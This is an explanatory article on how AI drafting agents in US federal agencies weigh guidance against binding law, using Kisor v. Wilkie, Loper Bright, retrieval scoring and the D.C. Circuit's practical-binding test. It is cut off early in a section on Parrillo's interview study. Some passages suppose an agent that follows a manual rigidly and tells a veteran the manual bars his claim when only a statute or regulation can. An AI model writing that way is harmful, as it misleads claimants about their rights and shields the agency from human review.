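# How AI Agents in Government Agencies Should Weigh Guidance Against Binding Rules

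## Binding rules, guidance and precedent, and where AI works with them

Government agencies in the United States rely on several layers of text when they decide cases and write rules. The Constitution and statutes passed by Congress are at the top. Below them are regulations with the force of law, called legislative rules. Agencies also produce a much larger body of guidance, which explains law or announces policy but lacks the force of law. Guidance includes interpretive rules, which explain what the agency thinks a statute or regulation means; policy statements, which explain how the agency plans to use its discretion; and most staff manuals. Agencies also use past decisions, both their own and those of courts.

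Agencies now use AI systems, most of them built on language models, to search these texts and draft from them. Some are AI agents, which carry out a task over several steps, such as reading a file, finding the rules and drafting a decision. An agent needs an order of authority, a ranking that settles which source prevails when two conflict and how much weight each gets when they don't. American law already has one, though parts of it don't fit neatly into a numbered list.

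### One veteran's claim

The Supreme Court case *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019) began with an ordinary benefits claim. In 1982 James Kisor, a Vietnam War veteran, applied to the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) for disability benefits, citing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). The agency's psychiatrist found that he did not have PTSD, and the VA denied the claim. In 2006 Kisor asked the VA to reopen the case. A new psychiatric report supported his claim, and the VA agreed to pay benefits, but only from 2006.

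Whether Kisor would get more than twenty years of back pay then depended on the word "relevant" in a VA regulation. The agency could pay retroactively if it found "relevant official service department records" that it had not considered the first time. Kisor had presented two new records confirming that he took part in Operation Harvest Moon, a military action. The Board of Veterans' Appeals, the VA's internal appeals body, ruled them irrelevant because the VA had denied his claim for lack of a diagnosis and had never disputed his combat service. Kisor argued that a record can be relevant if it relates to some other criterion for benefits.

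An AI drafter now receives the file with four texts. The first is the statute on effective dates, under which an award on a reopened claim generally starts no earlier than the application to reopen. The second is the regulation, with its exception for newly found service records. The other two, invented for this example, are a manual passage in which the VA directs claims examiners to treat a record as relevant only if it answers the reason for the earlier denial, and an old Board decision in which a different veteran with similar records won his back pay.

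A careful human drafter would take the default date from the statute, then ask whether the regulation makes an exception for the case. The result has to rest on the regulation, because that is the text with legal force on the disputed point. If the VA requires examiners to follow the manual, the drafter follows it, but presents its reading of "relevant" as the VA's interpretation and cites the regulation as the ground for the outcome. The drafter should also check the old decision before relying on it. Board decisions bind only in the case they decide, so this one only shows how a judge once reasoned, but a supervisor should hear about it because it goes against the manual. An AI drafter should do the same, which requires some way to tell which text is the statute, the regulation, the manual or the old decision.

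### The ranking, from the Constitution to the manual

*Domesticating Guidance* (Strauss, 2019) describes a hierarchy of law-like documents in which each level resolves questions the level above left open and leaves finer ones to the level below. The table adds the two kinds of precedent to this hierarchy.

| Source | Who makes it, and how | Public | Staff | Agency head | Courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
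| Constitution | Ratifying states; amendments are rare | Seldom directly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Statute | Congress, normally with the President's signature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Legislative rule | The agency head signs it, usually after public notice and comment | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the agency amends it | Yes, if it is valid |
| Court precedent | Judges, in deciding a case | Yes, through later cases | Yes | Yes, where the court has jurisdiction | Lower courts, and usually the same court |
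| Agency precedent | The agency head or an appeals body, in deciding a case | Only after publication or actual notice | Yes | Must follow it or explain a change | No |
| Interpretive rule | Agency officials, with no comment period | Not by itself | Usually | Free to revise it | No, though it may earn weight |
| Policy statement | Agency officials, with no comment period | No | If leadership so directs | Free to revise it | No |
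| Manual | Usually a program office | No | Usually | Usually not | No |

Several cells hide arguments. Lawyers widely agree that policy statements do not bind, but the Congressional Research Service's *Agency Use of Guidance Documents* (2021) reports less agreement about interpretive rules, and in particular about whether an agency must keep its discretion to depart from one case by case. (The Service is the research arm of Congress.)

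Court precedent is hard to place on the list because a court decision takes roughly the rank of the text it interprets. A Supreme Court reading of a statute therefore overrides a regulation that conflicts with it. An agent that had learned the list as a fixed ranking, with precedent in fourth place, would wrongly follow the regulation.

The term "manual" describes a document's format, not the legal status of its contents, which can change from one paragraph to the next. A single page may reproduce a regulation word for word, add the agency's reading of it, and finish with instructions on which form to use. The regulation keeps its legal force when reproduced in a manual, while the instructions about the form have no force outside the office.

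The entry on agency precedent comes from a provision of the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies act. As Strauss explains, an agency may cite a past order, an interpretation, a policy statement or a staff manual against a private party only if it has indexed and published the document, or if the party had actual and timely notice of its terms. This is an unusually concrete requirement for software. A drafting system that searches internal files can find a correct, current memo that the agency still cannot use against the person whose case it is deciding.

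### Notice and comment, and why guidance escapes it

An agency usually makes a legislative rule in three steps, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026). It publishes a proposed rule, gives interested parties a chance to comment, and publishes a final rule after considering the comments and responding to the significant ones. The final rule generally has to appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, at least 30 days before it takes effect, and people it affects can challenge it in court as soon as it does.

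The APA exempts guidance from both the comment period and the 30-day wait, on the reasoning that guidance adds no duty of its own. Strauss gives the example of a regulation that caps sulfur dioxide in a power plant's exhaust at five micrograms per cubic meter. Agency staff may then issue guidance on the equipment they will accept as meeting the cap. A plant that buys that equipment can rely on the guidance, and a plant that prefers another method can try to show that it also meets the cap. The duty comes from the regulation, and the public has already had its say on that. In *Kisor*, Justice Elena Kagan likewise wrote for four of the nine justices that an agency cannot punish anyone for violating its interpretation alone and has to show a breach of the underlying rule, on which the public had the chance to comment.

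Agencies also have a practical reason to use guidance. They can issue and withdraw it faster and with fewer staff than binding rules, and the public learns earlier what officials think. Critics argue that this lets an agency push people into complying with a text that nobody outside the agency had a chance to contest. Courts have developed a test for whether guidance binds in practice, and litigants often dispute it.

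Comment history is a poor marker of legal force, though, because the APA allows exceptions for legislative rules too. *Access Denied* (Minovi and Choiniere, 2025) counted roughly 600 final rules from six federal science agencies in the first six months of the second Trump administration and found that 182 had skipped notice and comment. Its publisher, the Union of Concerned Scientists, is an advocacy group that regards many of these omissions as evasion of the law. Whether or not it is right, a system that sorted documents by whether the public had commented on them would misclassify those 182 rules as guidance while officials kept enforcing them.

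### What courts give an agency's reading of the law

A text is binding if a decision-maker must apply it even when they think it is wrong. If they should consider the text but may still reject it, it deserves weight but does not bind them. Much of the confusion about guidance comes from mixing up these two ideas, and the courts' terms ("deference", "respect", "controlling weight") have not always made the difference clear.

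The older doctrine on weight comes from *Skidmore v. Swift & Co.*, a 1944 Supreme Court case. Under *Skidmore*, an agency's interpretation does not bind a court, but it may have "power to persuade", depending on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how valid its reasoning is and how consistent its position has been over time. A careful interpretation from a program office can therefore get more weight than a careless one from a cabinet secretary.

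*Skidmore* mattered less for forty years because courts applied a stronger doctrine from *Chevron*, a 1984 case. *Chevron* required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute it administered, even if they would have read the statute differently. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on June 28, 2024, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) traces the holding to the APA, which directs reviewing courts to "decide all relevant questions of law". In the majority's view, a statute has one best meaning, fixed when Congress enacted it, and ambiguity alone does not give the agency power to choose another.

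*Loper Bright* has two qualifications that matter for anyone building it into software. First, the best reading of a statute is sometimes that Congress left the choice to the agency. The Fair Labor Standards Act, for example, exempts certain companionship workers "as such terms are defined and delimited by regulations of the Secretary", and courts have to respect that delegation. Words such as "appropriate" and "reasonable" can also leave the agency room to make policy. Second, decisions that upheld particular agency actions under *Chevron* remain good law, so a drafter should not discard a 2005 decision just because *Chevron* has been overruled.

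A separate doctrine, set out in Kisor's case, governs agencies' readings of their own regulations. The lower court had found the word "relevant" ambiguous and deferred to the Board. Kisor asked the Supreme Court to abolish this kind of deference, known as *Auer* deference after a 1997 case. The Court kept it but set out its limits. A judge must first exhaust the ordinary tools of interpretation (text, structure, history, purpose) and find that the regulation is still genuinely ambiguous. The agency's reading must then be reasonable. Even a reasonable reading gets controlling weight only if it is the agency's official position, draws on its expertise in some way, and reflects "fair and considered judgment", which rules out a position adopted for a lawsuit or one that unfairly surprises the people the agency regulates. The Supreme Court sent the case back because the lower court had been too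 quick to find ambiguity and to assume that deference followed.

How long *Kisor* will last is uncertain. The APA provision behind *Loper Bright* covers regulations as well as statutes, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted by the Congressional Research Service, thinks the two decisions sit together "uneasily". The Supreme Court is already considering a related doctrine in *Beaird v. United States*, where the question is whether judges must still defer to the Sentencing Commission's commentary on its own guidelines. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Supreme Court to Revisit Stinson Deference* (2026), by a lawyer who was lead counsel in *Loper Bright*, treats the case as a test of how far that decision reaches, while accepting that *Auer* deference still stands. At the argument in October 2026, the Court appeared skeptical of ending the deference, according to Law360's *Justices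 Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary*. Justice Neil Gorsuch worried that keeping it could blow a "pretty big hole" in the Court's recent rejection of such doctrines, Law360's *Could A Criminal Sentencing Case Upend Loper Bright?* reported.

Evidence on how agencies have fared in court since *Loper Bright* is mixed. Craig (2025) found that lower federal courts struck down new agency rules almost 84 percent of the time but treated agency orders quite differently, and added that many of the rules would have been vulnerable anyway. *Courts Back Agencies Despite Loper Bright Ruling, DOJ Says* (Lucero, 2026) reports a Justice Department attorney's statement that appellate courts have mostly upheld agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, though the attorney's department defends those readings in court. The two claims could both be true, since Craig's is about new rules and the attorney's is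 about interpretations on appeal.

### A court's deference and an employee's duty

None of these doctrines settles what a claims examiner must do with the manual. *Loper Bright* applies to judges and does not directly bind agencies, which remain free to interpret the statutes they administer, as they must whenever they act. If nobody challenges an agency's interpretation in court, the agency will probably be the only body that interprets the statute.

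An employee's duty to follow guidance comes instead from the employer. Strauss notes that agency leadership and staff may treat guidance as internal law, and that an employee who ignores it might face discipline. Congress has occasionally put such a duty into a statute. For example, it told the Secretary responsible for the Food and Drug Administration to ensure that staff depart from guidance only with "appropriate justification and supervisory concurrence". Such guidance is internally binding, meaning that staff must follow it although it does not bind the public or the courts.

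How much weight a court gives guidance does not determine whether agency staff must follow it. A judge may give a manual passage no weight because a junior office wrote it without giving reasons, yet every examiner in the agency may still have to follow it. A thoughtful interpretation in a government brief may persuade a judge without creating any duty for staff. While two courts in turn considered *Auer* deference in Kisor's case, an examiner with a similar file still had to follow whatever instructions the VA had in force.

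An AI agent can give guidance too little weight or too much. One that has learned from a lot of commentary on *Loper Bright* might conclude that agency interpretations no longer count and start drafting without following the manual. Another might notice that examiners always follow the manual and write to a veteran that the manual bars the claim, when legally only the statute or the regulation can bar it. The second error seems more likely because the files an agent learns from are full of examiners following the manual.

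Court doctrine still has some influence on agency staff. In a 2014 survey of staff who draft regulations, cited by the Congressional Research Service, 38 percent agreed or strongly agreed that they would interpret statutes less aggressively without *Chevron*, and another 45 percent somewhat agreed. Doctrine reaches staff slowly, as the agency's lawyers revise the guidance. Once a court has settled the best meaning of a statute, the agency generally cannot adopt a different one. Older guidance that rests on the rejected reading must then be removed, but until someone does so, it stays in the document store and looks the same as the other documents there.

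### How much guidance there is

Agencies produce far more guidance than regulations, though nobody has a good count. In 1992 Strauss measured how much shelf space each took up. Internal Revenue Service regulations filled about a foot, and its rulings and similar publications closer to twenty feet. Federal Aviation Administration rules filled two inches, and its technical guidance well over forty feet. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's power plant safety rules filled three-sixteenths of an inch, and the related guidance nine and three-quarter inches. The ratios of guidance to rules were roughly 20, 240 and 52 to one.

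The most often quoted counts of federal guidance documents today come from Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group that sues agencies over such documents. The foundation's *How agencies make law without making law* (Caruso, 2026) reports more than 73,000 across federal agencies in fall 2020 and more than 107,000 by summer 2022. The first count followed an executive order that required agencies to list their guidance online, so some of the increase may come from agencies listing existing documents late. The order of magnitude is plausible.

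Caruso also describes a case in which the layers conflicted. Flowline Alaska, a family pipe business, bought 455 acres in the town of North Pole to expand its storage. The Army Corps of Engineers relied on a guidance document called the Alaska Supplement to declare 200 of those acres protected under the Clean Water Act because they held permafrost wetlands. The owner, represented by the Foundation, argued that a 1987 national wetlands manual, under which permafrost could not qualify, should prevail over the Supplement. He lost at every level, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2019. A retrieval system would rank the statute, the manual and the Supplement as highly relevant to those 200 acres, but the lawsuit was about which of them governed.

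### What AI does in agencies in 2026

Rule drafting has drawn the most attention. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) describes a reported plan at the Department of Transportation to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini model, and a Treasury Department tool that identifies regulations for rescission and drafts regulatory documents. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, developed another tool, SweetREX. According to Public Citizen, a consumer group that opposes AI in rulemaking, SweetREX is intended for choosing regulations to eliminate, analyzing comments and drafting the final rule, with human oversight at the agency's discretion. A contributor to the Yale Journal on Regulation notes that SweetREX runs mainly on Gemini, so the government probably knows little about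 how the model was trained.

Agencies also use AI to analyze public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which excerpts a Bloomberg report, describes a generative tool at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that classifies commenters as supporting, opposing or neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation has an agentic system that sorts comments by category and sentiment. When deciding individual cases, agencies use AI to search policy, summarize cases and draft decisions, as with the Social Security Administration's tools.

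Staffing explains some of AI's appeal. The Department of Transportation, with a workforce of about 57,000, has lost almost 4,000 people since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 attorneys, according to PYMNTS, a trade outlet relaying a ProPublica investigation. Attorneys are the people who would notice a draft treating a policy statement as a rule.

Outsiders can see only part of how agencies use AI. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026) explains that a 2022 statute requires agencies to publish inventories of their AI uses. But an inventory lists tools, and a litigant would need to know which rule a tool helped to write. Law professor Bridget Dooling says in an abstract that agencies do not acknowledge AI use in specific rulemakings, and that AI-written text can pass undetected (Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*,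 2026).

### Retrieval, and what a relevance score leaves out

Ascher notes that a language model may answer a specific question poorly from its training alone, and that the usual remedy is to supply the relevant material in the prompt or through retrieval. Retrieval means finding passages in a document store and giving them to the model as the basis for its answer.

In a common design, software first cuts every document into passages of a few hundred words. A second model, the embedding model, converts each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, so that passages with similar meanings get similar vectors. When an examiner types a question, the system converts that too and scores each passage by how closely the two vectors align:

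score(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The score is near 1 when the texts are close in meaning and near 0 when they have little to do with each other. The system pastes the highest-scoring passages, perhaps ten, into the model's prompt. Older keyword systems instead score a passage by how often the question's words occur in it and how rare those words are elsewhere.

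Either way, the only inputs are the words of the question and the passage. Legal force depends on who adopted a text, under what power and by what procedure, and those facts are mostly missing from the text itself. Some documents do carry a sign of their status, such as a notice on page one that they create no binding requirements. But cutting such a document into passages separates the notice from a passage on page forty that may well contain the word "must".

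Kisor's file shows that the errors are likely to favor sources with less legal authority. Suppose the examiner asks whether a new combat record is relevant when the VA first denied the claim for lack of a PTSD diagnosis. The manual passage addresses almost the same question in almost the same words, and the old Board decision discusses similar facts at length. The regulation shares a few terms with the question, and the statute, which concerns effective dates, shares almost none. A similarity ranking would probably return them in that order, which is close to the reverse of their legal rank.

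The volume of guidance makes this worse. In 1992, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's ratio was 52 parts guidance to one part regulation. On the crude assumption that every passage is equally likely to appear in the top ten search results, the chance that no regulation appears is (52/53)^10, or about 83 percent. The chance is about 61 percent at the tax agency's ratio and 96 percent at the aviation agency's. A system that does nothing deliberate to account for authority starts from odds like these, although real searches are not random and a good one will often find the regulation.

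Human reviewers catch some authority errors. Ascher argues that agencies should avoid AI outputs that are harder to verify than to produce. In Ascher's example, a lawyer can check whether a rule fits the holding of one case but can hardly check a claim that it fits all relevant precedent. Authority errors are hard to check for the same reason. A reviewer can confirm in a minute that the manual contains the quoted sentence, but must redo the legal research to confirm that no regulation or court decision overrides it.

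Each passage has to be labeled with the missing facts before the search: the type of source, who issued it, whether the agency has published it, and whether it is still in force. One number for "authority" would not be enough, because the same text can bind one reader and not another. The manual passage in Kisor's file binds the examiner who drafts the first decision. The Board that hears the appeal is not bound by department manuals under VA regulations, so an agent drafting for the Board would have to treat the same passage as advice.

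## The courts' test for guidance that binds in practice

People affected by an agency's policy statement can argue in court that it is really a legislative rule, whatever the agency calls it. If the judges agree, they can set the statement aside because the agency skipped notice and comment. They decide partly by looking at how officials used the document after issuing it. An agency could therefore label a passage "guidance" in good faith and still lose because its staff or software applied the passage to everyone without exception.

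Most of the leading decisions come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many challenges to national agencies.

### A gas shortage and a corn mold

In the early 1970s, pipeline companies did not have enough natural gas for all their customers. They could cut deliveries based on their contracts or on how customers used the gas, and the Federal Power Commission preferred the second method. In January 1973, without asking for comments, the Commission issued Order No. 467, a "Statement of Policy" that ranked nine categories of use. Homes and small businesses came first, and the largest customers on interruptible service came last. Power companies ranked low because they burned gas in boilers, and they sued.

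In *Pacific Gas and Electric Company v. Federal Power Commission* (1974), the D.C. Circuit rejected a challenge to a Commission order ranking which customers should get natural gas first in a shortage. The judges looked at what an agency has to do the next time it decides a case. If it has a legislative rule, the agency asks whether the facts fit the rule and whether to waive it, and the parties generally cannot reopen the underlying policy. A policy statement does not establish a "binding norm", so the agency must defend the policy "just as if the policy statement had never been issued". The Commission had promised to do that, and pipelines and their customers could bring evidence against the ranking or its use on a particular system. The judges added that without the order the Commission would have been following a secret policy instead of a published one.

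Thirteen years later, the same court reached the opposite result in *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987; full text in Open Casebook's *Non-Legislative Rules*). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set an "action level" of 20 parts per billion for aflatoxins, which are by-products of common molds, and producers who shipped corn above that level risked enforcement. The majority held that the action level was a legislative rule and could not stand without notice and comment.

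The majority asked whether the action level had a present binding effect and whether it left officials genuinely free to use their discretion. It gave a little deference to the FDA's own label for the action level, but much more weight to the FDA's wording. The agency's regulations said that action levels "define" when food is adulterated and may "prohibit" any detectable amount of a substance. The FDA had also told South Carolina's agriculture department by telegram that corn above the level, if shipped outside an approved plan, would be "considered adulterated and subject to condemnation". The FDA's best argument was that it would still have to prove in court that the corn was adulterated, not just that it exceeded the action level. The majority accepted this but found that the FDA had bound itself, since its lawyer conceded that prosecuting a producer whose corn was under 20 parts per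 billion would be very difficult.

Both agencies allowed exceptions, but the judges drew opposite conclusions from them. Gas customers could petition for relief in extraordinary circumstances, which the court took as a sign of flexibility. Corn producers could ask for an exemption for "unlawfully contaminated" food, and the court read that wording as a sign that the action level already made the food unlawful. The real difference seems to be that the gas customers could also challenge the policy itself. An exception procedure is weak evidence of discretion if applicants have to concede the rule to use it.

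Judge Kenneth Starr, dissenting in the corn case, would have asked only what the agency must prove in a later proceeding. Under his test, a pronouncement is law if the agency has to show only that someone violated it, but not if the agency must justify it under the statute and the facts. This test is easier to apply, though Starr admitted that agencies might then disguise regulations as guidance, a danger he thought "more theoretical than real". The Supreme Court's decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025) increased what agencies may have to defend later. The justices held that a trial court in a civil enforcement case need not accept the Federal Communications Commission's reading of a statute, even though nobody had challenged the agency's order when it came out.

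### Interpretive rules get a different question

Under a 1977 regulation, mine operators must report within ten days when a miner is "diagnosed" with certain lung diseases. Operators wanted to know whether an abnormal chest x-ray counted as a diagnosis. In three policy letters in 1991 and 1992, the Mine Safety and Health Administration answered that it did if the miner had a history of exposure to harmful dust and the x-ray scored 1/0 or higher on a 12-step international scale. For disputed x-rays, the agency eventually settled on a panel of up to three readers, with the majority deciding. The agency stated these positions firmly, and an operator who failed to report could face a penalty.

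In the D.C. Circuit's *American Min. Congress v. Mine Safety & Health Admin* (1993), the court nevertheless held that the letters were interpretive rules and needed no comment period. Judge Stephen Williams put four questions, and a yes to any of them would have made the letters legislative:

1. Without the letters, would the agency lack an adequate legal basis for enforcement?
2. Had the agency published them in the Code of Federal Regulations?
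3. Had it explicitly invoked its general power to make legislative rules?
4. Did the letters effectively amend an earlier legislative rule?

The 1977 regulation already imposed the duty to report diagnoses, and the letters only made that duty more exact. The D.C. Circuit did not think an interpretation becomes legislative "merely because it supplies crisper and more detailed lines" than the text it explains.

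An interpretive rule can therefore be firm, at least under this test, as long as the statute or regulation already imposed the duty. Much of a typical manual is interpretation, so a manual isn't invalid just because it is firm. However, courts do not always separate the two inquiries, and the majority in the corn case treated its criteria as covering interpretive rules too.

The Supreme Court protected agencies' freedom to change their interpretations in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015). The Labor Department had advised in 2006 that mortgage loan officers were exempt from overtime pay, then reversed itself in 2010, without a comment period either time. Under D.C. Circuit precedent, an agency needed notice and comment to significantly change its definitive interpretation of a regulation. The justices unanimously rejected that precedent. The Congressional Research Service explains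 that courts cannot require more procedure than the APA does, and that the APA exempts interpretive rules from notice and comment.

Some critics think the practical test for policy statements has the same defect, because judges using it demand a comment period for documents Congress exempted from one. Defenders usually answer that a court applying the test only decides which of the statute's categories a document belongs in, and adds no procedure of its own. The Supreme Court did not settle that argument in *Perez*.

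### From the wording to the record

The most quoted account of practical binding effect comes from a dispute over air pollution permits. Under the Clean Air Act, large polluters need operating permits, which states issue and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can block. In a 1992 regulation, EPA required states to add periodic monitoring to a permit if the underlying emission standard had none. In 1998, two EPA officials signed a 19-page guidance document that went much further by requiring states to judge whether the monitoring already in most standards was good enough, and to add more if it wasn't.

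In *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2000), the D.C. Circuit said that a guidance document is binding for practical purposes if the agency treats it as controlling in the field, bases enforcement on it, or leads companies and states to expect that a permit will fail without compliance. The EPA document in that case ended with a disclaimer that its policies were "intended solely as guidance". The court called this boilerplate, which EPA had attached to all its guidance since 1991, and cited an early article in which Strauss had dismissed it as "a charade". The rest of the document, the court wrote, "reads like a ukase", meaning a tsar's decree. Every state had followed the guidance except perhaps Florida and Texas. Companies reported that state officials were using it to insist on continuous smoke monitors where the standard called for a trained observer to look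 at the plume.

All this established only that the court could hear the case. The D.C. Circuit then compared the guidance with the 1992 regulation and found that EPA had in effect amended the regulation. When EPA issued the regulation, it promised to fix any federal standard with inadequate monitoring through a new rulemaking. In the guidance, it instead told states to fix these standards permit by permit. A single stack test could cost tens of thousands of dollars, so a state that required monthly instead of yearly tests would substantially change a plant's obligations.

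EPA did better in *National Mining Association v. McCarthy* (2014). It had instructed its staff to recommend limits on mining projects in water permits, but states could ignore the recommendations and EPA could not base enforcement on them. The D.C. Circuit declined to review the guidance at that stage, though a company could still challenge a permit denial later. According to the Congressional Research Service, the court has since said that whether it can review guidance and whether the guidance is a legislative rule are "related but separate" inquiries. A court can therefore agree to review guidance and still uphold the agency's procedure because the guidance is not a legislative rule.

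Courts sometimes count how often an agency has departed from its guidance when deciding whether the guidance binds in practice. The Federal Communications Commission called its schedule of fines a policy statement and claimed discretion to depart from it. It had used the schedule 300 times and pointed to eight departures. According to the Congressional Research Service, the D.C. Circuit doubted that most of the eight involved real discretion and set the schedule aside.

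*Texas v. United States* took this approach to a program that had not yet started. In November 2014 the Secretary of Homeland Security directed officials to set up a process for granting "deferred action", a temporary reprieve from deportation, to parents of citizens and lawful permanent residents. Applicants had to meet listed criteria, and officials were to decide "case by case". A district judge blocked the plan after examining how the department had run a similar program for people who arrived as children. Officials had refused only a small share of those applications, and the government could not produce an application that met the criteria but was refused because an official had exercised individual discretion.

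The Fifth Circuit (2015) upheld the injunction. It stressed that the department was doing more than declining to deport people, because deferred action would make them "lawfully present" and eligible for benefits such as subsidized Texas driver's licenses. In deciding whether it could review the program at all, the court counted the lack of clear evidence of case-by-case decisions against the government. The Supreme Court split four to four in 2016, which left the injunction in place without setting a national precedent.

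### The test as a procedure

For a policy statement, judges who use the practical test work through roughly these steps:

1. *Read the text.* Words such as "must" and "will" point toward a binding rule and "may" points away from one. In *General Electric v. EPA*, commands on the face of the document were enough. A disclaimer helps little when the surrounding pages consist of orders.
2. *Look at how officials use it.* The evidence can include decisions, enforcement files, letters to the public, and what applicants reasonably expect to happen if they don't comply.
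3. *Ask whether officials are free to depart.* Someone must have the power to reach a different result even when the listed criteria point the other way, and a court may want examples.

A court can strike down the document for failing either of the first two steps. The third step often decides close cases, and judges disagree about whose freedom it concerns.

In her dissent in *State of Texas v. USA*, Judge Carolyn King argued that the memorandum's text required officials to use discretion, and that the district court had dismissed this language as "pretext" before any official had applied the memorandum. Its criteria called for judgment, and officials could refuse anyone for whom deferred action seemed "inappropriate". More fundamentally, King saw nothing wrong with narrowing the choices of line officials, because she considered channeling discretion the point of a policy statement. The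 Justice Department added that Congress had given the discretion to the Secretary, who could tell subordinates how to use it, and that departments could hardly function if every such instruction needed public comment.

On the other side, the district court thought it decisive that the memorandum "virtually extinguished" the discretion of the people handling applications. The judges in *Appalachian Power* also counted it against EPA that its field officials had to apply the agency's position. This focus is realistic for most applicants, since the line official's decision is the only one they'll ever get. But used alone, it would turn nearly every staff manual into a legislative rule, and even the majority in the corn case recognized that guidelines usefully inform officers in the field. It is probably better to ask whether a person can get a real hearing for a different result somewhere in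 the agency, without a greater burden than they can bear.

### Anthony's charge and the reply

The law professor Robert Anthony made much of the case for judging guidance by how agencies use it in practice. The court in *Appalachian Power* cited his 1992 *Duke Law Journal* article when it explained how guidance can bind in practice. Anthony argued that agencies routinely use policy statements and manuals to bind the public, and that this is unlawful. An applicant who knows that officials will refuse anything outside the guidance can comply or pay to contest the refusal, and most comply. The agency then often avoids judicial review as well as public comment, since people who comply have little reason to sue. Anthony made an exception for documents that merely interpret existing law.

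Ronald Levin, another administrative law scholar, and others reply that the test penalizes agencies for being consistent and clear. An office that explains exactly what it will do and then treats like cases alike creates more evidence of a binding norm than one that writes vaguely and decides erratically. Agencies that fear this outcome may publish less, and their staff will then follow habits that outsiders cannot see. The Congressional Research Service reports a middle position, that the pressure to follow guidance is often institutional and can be explained without "bureaucratic bad faith."

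Levin's side seems to need only the first step of the test to argue that plain wording helps the public and that judges who penalize it encourage evasive drafting. Its argument is less convincing about the record of decisions. Identical outcomes can mean that the cases were alike or that officials didn't listen, and a court can tell which by checking what officials did when someone gave them a reason to depart from the guidance.

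### Changes of policy in Washington

Presidents have tried to control guidance directly. In 2007 George W. Bush issued an order that brought significant guidance under White House review, and his budget office issued a bulletin telling agencies to avoid mandatory language in such documents unless they were describing a statute or regulation. Barack Obama revoked the order but kept the bulletin. In 2019 Donald Trump issued Executive Order 13891, which required agencies to list their guidance online, rescind guidance they no longer wanted, take comments on significant documents, and let the public petition for changes.

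The Justice Department had acted earlier, in 2017, when Attorney General Jeff Sessions barred it from issuing guidance that effectively bound the public. A 2018 memorandum also stopped its lawyers from using civil enforcement cases to turn other agencies' guidance into binding rules. Joe Biden revoked Executive Order 13891 on his first day in office in January 2021, and Attorney General Merrick Garland withdrew the department's restrictions that July. When the Labor Department dropped its own rule on guidance, it complained that it had lost "necessary flexibility".

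Federal policy changed again in 2025. On January 20 Trump revoked the Biden order that had revoked the 2019 order, but he did not expressly restore the 2019 order. Executive Order 14192, issued on January 31, required agencies to identify ten existing regulations to repeal for each new one, and defined "regulation" broadly enough to include guidance. On February 5 Attorney General Pam Bondi rescinded Garland's memorandum and reinstated the Sessions ban.

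None of these orders amended the APA, so the courts' test did not change. The orders do affect which documents are in force, since an agency may withdraw a memo under one president and reissue it unchanged under the next.

### What a court would want to know about an agent

Suppose an agency gives its examiners an AI agent that drafts decisions, and the drafts follow the manual in every case. A claimant sues, arguing that the manual has become a legislative rule.

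The analysis starts with the kind of passage the agent was following. The invented manual passage in Kisor's file, on when a service record is "relevant", interprets a word in a regulation. Under *American Mining*, applying that reading every time would not by itself make it legislative. A manual provision barring any record submitted more than a year after the claim would be different, because the regulation has no such deadline. When a passage concerns discretion, such as when to order a second medical examination, the agent's record of following it matters much more.

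A court could start by counting departures from the policy. If an open-minded office would depart from it in a share *p* of cases, and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no departures in *n* cases is (1 − p)^n. With *p* at 1 percent and *n* at 300, that is about 5 percent. An agent could process 300 cases in a morning, so an agency might build up a damaging record before anyone checked it. But the count means little unless the court also knows how many claimants offered a reason to depart. Three hundred routine files with no departures are unremarkable, but it would look much worse if 30 files contained serious arguments for an exception and no draft discussed one.

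The court would also want to see the agent's instructions. If the developers told it to apply the manual without exception, or the software offers only the outcomes the manual allows, the agent isn't free to depart from the manual, and the agency has to show that a human is. The court would then ask whether examiners have authority to reject a draft because the policy fits the case badly, how often they have done so, and whether supervisors send such decisions back. Requiring an examiner's approval proves little if examiners almost never withhold it. Letters to claimants matter as well, because telling them "the manual does not permit this" leads them to expect that arguing is useless.

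Some of this evidence would be better than what the judges had in *Texas*, where they had to infer from an older program whether future officials would exercise discretion. King thought that inference unfair. An agency that has kept the exact version of its agent can rerun an old file with a strong argument for departure added and see whether the draft addresses it. The claimant's lawyer could ask for the same test.

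## Why human officials follow guidance rigidly: an interview study

Human officials can follow guidance as closely as the agent in that lawsuit. To find out why, the Yale law professor Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people who write guidance, apply it or deal with its effects. His *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019) concludes that the rigidity is real but that officials seldom set out to coerce anyone. Most of the causes he found do not involve bad intentions, and some would also affect software, so replacing officials with software might not solve the problem.

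### Who Parrillo interviewed

Court decisions are poor evidence of how officials behave. Few guidance documents reach a judge, and judges mostly look at the wording of those that do. Parrillo found only one appellate decision, *Texas*, that clearly relied on officials' rigid practice alone to find guidance binding.

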